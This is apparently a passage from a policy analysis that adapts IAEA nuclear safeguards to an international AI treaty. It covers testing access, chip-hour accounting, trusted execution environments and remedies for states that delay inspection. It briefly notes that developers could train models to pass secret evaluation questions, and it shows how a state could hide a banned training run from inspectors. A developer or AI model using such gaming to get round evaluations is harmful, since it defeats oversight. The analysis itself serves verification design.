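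### Why agreements with companies are not enough

Some members of the network already test unreleased models under agreements with their developers. On 5 May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

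These agreements give the US government's evaluators access that any international evaluator would want, but they give foreign and international bodies no rights. Those bodies are not parties to the agreements, whose announced purpose is to inform the US government. The Vienna conventions' rules on outsiders apply only to treaties, but under ordinary contract law an outsider usually gets no rights either, unless the parties meant to benefit it. The United States also does not promise any other government in these agreements that the company will cooperate.

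Britain's AI Security Institute had tested leading companies' models before release, but only because the companies volunteered them. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The first report relied on two unnamed sources, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), but a British official confirmed it the next day.

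The White House reversed the request within about three weeks, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a newspaper report carried by The Straits Times. Britain is a close American ally and coordinates the network, but it had no right it could invoke while the request stood. If the United States had promised access in an agreement with an international evaluator, the same request would probably have been a breach. Under Article 27 of the 1986 convention, a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach.

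The second agreement therefore has to bind the state, and the state has to pass any laws needed to make its companies cooperate. Contracts with companies could still settle practical matters, such as which room the testers use. The White House said it went first so that it could secure American systems before foreign partners received the models. That reason was understandable, and other governments would probably want the same privilege. An agreement could give the home government a head start of perhaps thirty days, as long as the evaluator's access begins on a fixed date rather than when the government says it has finished.

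An evaluator could save work by relying on national institutes' results, but it would need to check them. The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Other governments also cannot read the voluntary testing framework that the White House completed in August 2026 but has not published, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

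### A joint agreement for the European Union

The NPT lets states conclude a safeguards agreement together, an option that accommodated Euratom. The EU could ask for the same in an AI treaty. A joint agreement would spare the EU's smaller members a negotiation that few of their officials have time for, and would let the evaluator work with one regulator instead of 27.

The EU has the legal capacity to make international agreements, but national security remains the responsibility of its member states. Any clause on military or intelligence computing would therefore probably need their signatures too, and one slow parliament could delay the whole agreement. In trade policy, the EU has avoided this problem by applying most of its agreement with Canada provisionally since September 2017, without waiting for every national parliament to ratify. An AI agreement could likewise start with commercial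 data centres and add military ones later.

Governments outside the EU might worry that its AI Office would in effect inspect itself. INFCIRC/153 contains a reasonable compromise. It requires the IAEA to make full use of a state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication (paragraph 31), but also to make independent measurements (paragraph 7).

### Which clauses carry over

Many of the legal provisions in INFCIRC/153 would work for AI with little change because they govern relations between a state and an inspectorate. The clauses on physical material would need more adaptation.

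| Subject | INFCIRC/153 | AI agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National records (7, 31) | The state keeps accounts and the IAEA checks them | Carries over, as a register of chips and large training runs |
| Choice of inspectors (9, 85) | The state consents to each, with temporary inspectors for the first visits if this takes too long | Carries over |
| Compliance and disputes (18, 19, 22) | The Board can demand urgent action or report a failure to verify; arbitrators settle other disputes | Carries over if the evaluator has a similar board |
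| Exemptions (37) | Small amounts, by weight | Small clusters, with a limit that the board can lower |
| Military use (14) | The state may use material in non-explosive military activities without safeguards | Needs rewriting, or a state could move a cluster out of reach by giving it to the army |
| Transfers abroad (92) | Normally two weeks' notice before the state prepares material for shipping | Works for chips, but a company can send weights abroad in minutes |
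| Damage claims (17) | Settled under international law | Needs a rule on who pays for stolen weights |

A small sample of uranium shows what a batch contains and is useless for a bomb, but a copy of a model's weights is the whole model. An AI agreement therefore has to replace the right to take duplicate samples with a right to run tests without removing anything. Paragraph 8, under which the IAEA examines sensitive designs on the state's premises, is a better starting point than the sampling right.

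*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a technical version of this. A *trusted execution environment*, a protected area inside a chip, can be set to run only code that both sides have approved. The evaluator could test a model there without seeing its weights, and could check that the company deploys the same model it submitted. But according to the paper, existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. For the first few years, the agreement would also need ordinary precautions, such as a guarded room and a computer with no outside connection.

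Under paragraph 68, a state must report without delay if nuclear material may be missing, or if containment changes unexpectedly in a way that makes unauthorised removal possible. For model weights, the second condition should also become the main one, because a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. A company would then have to report a break-in before anyone knows whether the intruder copied the file.

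*Test results* need rules that INFCIRC/153 does not have. A detailed result might describe how to get a model to help with a biological weapon, so publishing it could be dangerous. The evaluator also has to keep its questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to answer them. According to AISI, the Canadian AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold hazardous data and successful ways round a model's safeguards. An agreement could likewise give every party the evaluator's overall conclusion but restrict the details to the host state, the developer and the few board members and staff who need them.

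In *data centres*, the nuclear method of accounting carries over surprisingly well. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to calculate the "material unaccounted for" in each area. Scher and Thiergart describe an equivalent, in which a data centre records how it has used its chips and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unverified for a banned training run. The number of chip-hours needed for a run is

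H = C / (3,600 × s × u),

where C is the size of the run in FLOP, s the speed of one chip per second and u the share of that speed the operators achieve. With the H100 figures used above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the banned level in the two draft treaties, needs about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. Its operators could therefore complete the banned run in a month if inspectors failed to account for just under 4 percent of its activity.

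If ten such data centres shared the work, each would have to hide only 0.4 percent. Scher and Thiergart suggest several ways to narrow the margin, including rerunning some declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and limiting the connections between groups of chips so the groups cannot train together efficiently. They also write that most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of further research. Counting chips and installing cameras are exceptions, and an agreement signed soon would have to rely heavily on them.

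### The IAEA tools that Krawec considers usable

Krawec, who assessed 24 of the tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states, comes to a more cautious conclusion about inventories. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, asked how hard each tool would be to build for AI, whether it needed international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start. Three examples illustrate the range:

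| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Source Information System, a database of public material on nuclear activities | A public database of model releases, company statements, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, for information beyond what a state must provide | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incidents and the results of safety tests | Medium |
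| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised list of nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

These ratings mostly reflect how easily somebody could introduce each tool today. Krawec rates the database highly because researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. The inventory scores low because no central body has the power to demand it. A treaty with a second agreement would create such a body, which would remove the main reason for the low rating.

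The database would still be useful, particularly for monitoring states whose agreements are late. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers and other material twice a day, and analysts check the entries for their assigned countries. An AI evaluator could start the same work on the day it opened, and might learn of a large new data centre well before it had any right to go inside. The database could not replace negotiations, because it could not show what the chips were doing, but it would help the evaluator decide which negotiations were urgent.

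### Remedies for delay

The simplest remedy is to annex a model text to the treaty, so that states have an agreement to sign from the first day. The NPT's first parties had to wait a year for INFCIRC/153. Once the IAEA had standard texts, states could conclude agreements quickly, as South Africa did. But drafters who annex a complete text must settle the inspection terms before anyone joins, which the second agreement is meant to avoid. A model text also wouldn't prevent slow ratification, which held up several NPT members for years after they had signed.

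*Default terms* also address ratification. The treaty would contain a short set of inspection rules that bind each state from the day it joins until its own agreement replaces them. The "guillotine" that the United States proposed in 1967 would have worked similarly after three years, but the Euratom states had it removed. The CWC has a narrow version for converted weapons factories.

INFCIRC/153 itself contains another precedent. The detailed subsidiary arrangements are due within 90 days of the agreement's entry into force, but under paragraph 40 the IAEA can start applying safeguards to the declared material without them. Inspectors' access narrows once these arrangements are complete, so the state has a reason to finish them. Default terms for AI could create the same incentive if they were safe for the state but a little less convenient than anything it would negotiate, for example by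 allowing more frequent visits.

The main weakness of default terms is that a state hoping to negotiate special treatment may refuse to join, because it would see them as the terms it was trying to avoid. The terms would also need to include the evaluator's duties on secrecy. Otherwise, states would have to admit inspectors who had not promised to keep what they learned secret.

Under *provisional application*, a state carries out an agreement before it enters into force. Article 25 of the 1986 convention allows this if the agreement provides for it or the negotiators agree to it in some other way. Syria applied the CWC provisionally after joining in September 2013, and inspectors arrived on 1 October, two weeks before the CWC formally bound it, though this early start did not make Syria's declarations complete. Provisional application would suit governments that have signed but are waiting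 for parliamentary approval.

Unless the negotiators have agreed otherwise, a state can end provisional application simply by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party. Iran has twice applied its Additional Protocol without ratifying it, and stopped both times. Some constitutions may also forbid a government from applying an important agreement before parliament has approved it. An AI agreement could require several months' notice before provisional application ends, which would at least give the evaluator time for a last round of visits.

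A treaty could also require states to *ratify both instruments together*. The five Euratom states came close to this when they signed their safeguards agreement before ratifying the NPT. The agreement still entered into force well after they joined, so a strict rule would have to require the agreement to be ready to take effect on the day the state joins. No state could then be a member without accepting inspection, but a state that was still negotiating would remain outside the treaty and could train any AI system it liked.

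The rule could also cause a deadlock if the treaty creates the agency. The agency could not sign anything until enough states had ratified the treaty, and those states could not ratify until the agency had signed. The drafters could avoid this by founding the agency under a separate charter, as happened with the IAEA, or by exempting the first group of parties from the rule for a limited time.

*Making chip supply conditional on an agreement* gives states a material reason to conclude one quickly. The NPT's export condition covers only the items supplied. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, went further and made comprehensive safeguards a condition of most new nuclear sales to non-nuclear-weapon states. Its members granted India an exemption in 2008, which shows that suppliers can waive such a rule for a sufficiently important buyer.

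Chips are a promising subject for this kind of condition because their supply chain is narrow and can be monitored, as Scher and Thiergart note. They add that concentrating AI computing in fewer countries, for instance through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. The condition would be weakest against a state that already has many chips, makes its own or buys smuggled ones. A state could also rent computing power abroad, so the condition would have to cover cloud services.

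Finally, some *terms could survive withdrawal*. Comprehensive safeguards agreements end when a state leaves the NPT, but the Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing foreign investments in energy for twenty years after a state withdraws. An investor won a claim against Italy on this basis after Italy left in 2016, although the award was later annulled. An AI agreement could keep inspection rights over chips that a state imported while it was a member. If the rights come from the treaty itself, Article 37 of the 1986 convention offers some support, because the parties to a treaty cannot revoke an outside organisation's right if they originally intended it to be irrevocable without that organisation's consent.

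An arbitrator can order a state to pay money but cannot force it to admit inspectors. An inspection right that continues after a state leaves the agreement would therefore mainly give other governments a firmer legal basis for cutting off chips or taking other measures. The evaluator's duty of secrecy should also continue, since the evaluator would still know the former member's secrets.

Default terms would probably do the most to shorten the delay before safeguards apply, and an agreement based on a model text annexed to the treaty could then replace them. Applying the second agreement provisionally helps only after a government has signed it. Making chip supplies conditional on the agreement helps most when a state has few chips of its own. Whether a state would accept these measures depends on what it has to lose.

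### A hypothetical with three states

Three imaginary countries, Westria, Norland and Sudria, join an AI treaty on 1 January 2027, when the treaty is already in force and the evaluator has enough staff. Westria hosts a leading AI developer. Norland has data centres but no such developer, and Sudria has neither.

The table assumes that every state uses all the time it has. Under the *NPT rule*, each state opens talks on the day it joins and brings its agreement into force on the last permitted day, 1 July 2028. The agreement copies INFCIRC/153's timetable, so the first report is due 30 days after the end of July and inspectors give a week's notice. Under the *default terms*, each state must register its chip clusters within 30 days of joining, and inspectors may then visit them on a week's notice. Both versions allow model tests on the developer's premises from 60 days after the report or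 register is due.

| State | First entry under the NPT rule | First entry under default terms | Likely objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westria | Data centres on 6 September 2028, model tests on 29 October 2028 | Data centres on 7 February 2027, model tests on 1 April 2027 | Its developer's secrets would depend on terms it had no chance to adapt |
| Norland | Data centres on 6 September 2028 | Data centres on 7 February 2027 | Foreign customers might move to countries outside the treaty |
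| Sudria | Nothing to visit; a special inspection from 1 July 2028, if it agrees | Nothing to visit; a challenge inspection from 31 January 2027, if the board approves one | Paperwork and cost, with little in return |

Inspectors would enter Westria and Norland nineteen months earlier under the default terms than under the NPT rule, but Westria would get no inspectors if the terms kept it out of the treaty. Over the first five years, inspectors would have about 40 months of access to Westria's data centres under the NPT rule and 59 months under the default terms. Judged only by months of access, the default terms are better as long as Westria is at least 68 percent as likely to join with them as without them (40 divided by 59). If Westria delayed its agreement as long as North Korea did, the NPT rule would give inspectors no access in those five years, and the default terms would be better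 if there were any chance of Westria accepting them.

The calculation values every month equally, and nobody knows the probabilities. It still shows that drafters can be patient with Westria if they expect it to negotiate honestly, but should insist on default terms if they expect it to stall. They could also offer Westria a concession that takes little time away from inspections, such as the thirty-day head start for its own testers.

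The chips in Norland's data centres may belong to a Westrian company and run a Westrian model. Norland can let inspectors count the chips and read the power meters, but it may have no lawful way to show them the model's weights. The agreements should therefore provide for hardware checks in the country where the data centre is located and model tests in the country where the developer is based. If Westria stays outside the treaty, Norland could require companies using its data centres to cooperate with the evaluator, though some customers would leave.

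Under the NPT rule, Sudria would probably be among the last to finish its second agreement, as most small states were, because its officials have more urgent work. Krawec suggests studying the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which gives states in good standing access to nuclear technology and training. An AI agency could offer Sudria similar help, such as testing the models its hospitals use. Under the default terms, Sudria would only have to send a one-page declaration that it has no cluster above the limit. The evaluator should keep its right to inspect after Sudria sends the declaration, so that Sudria does not become exempt, as Saudi Arabia was while it built a reactor.
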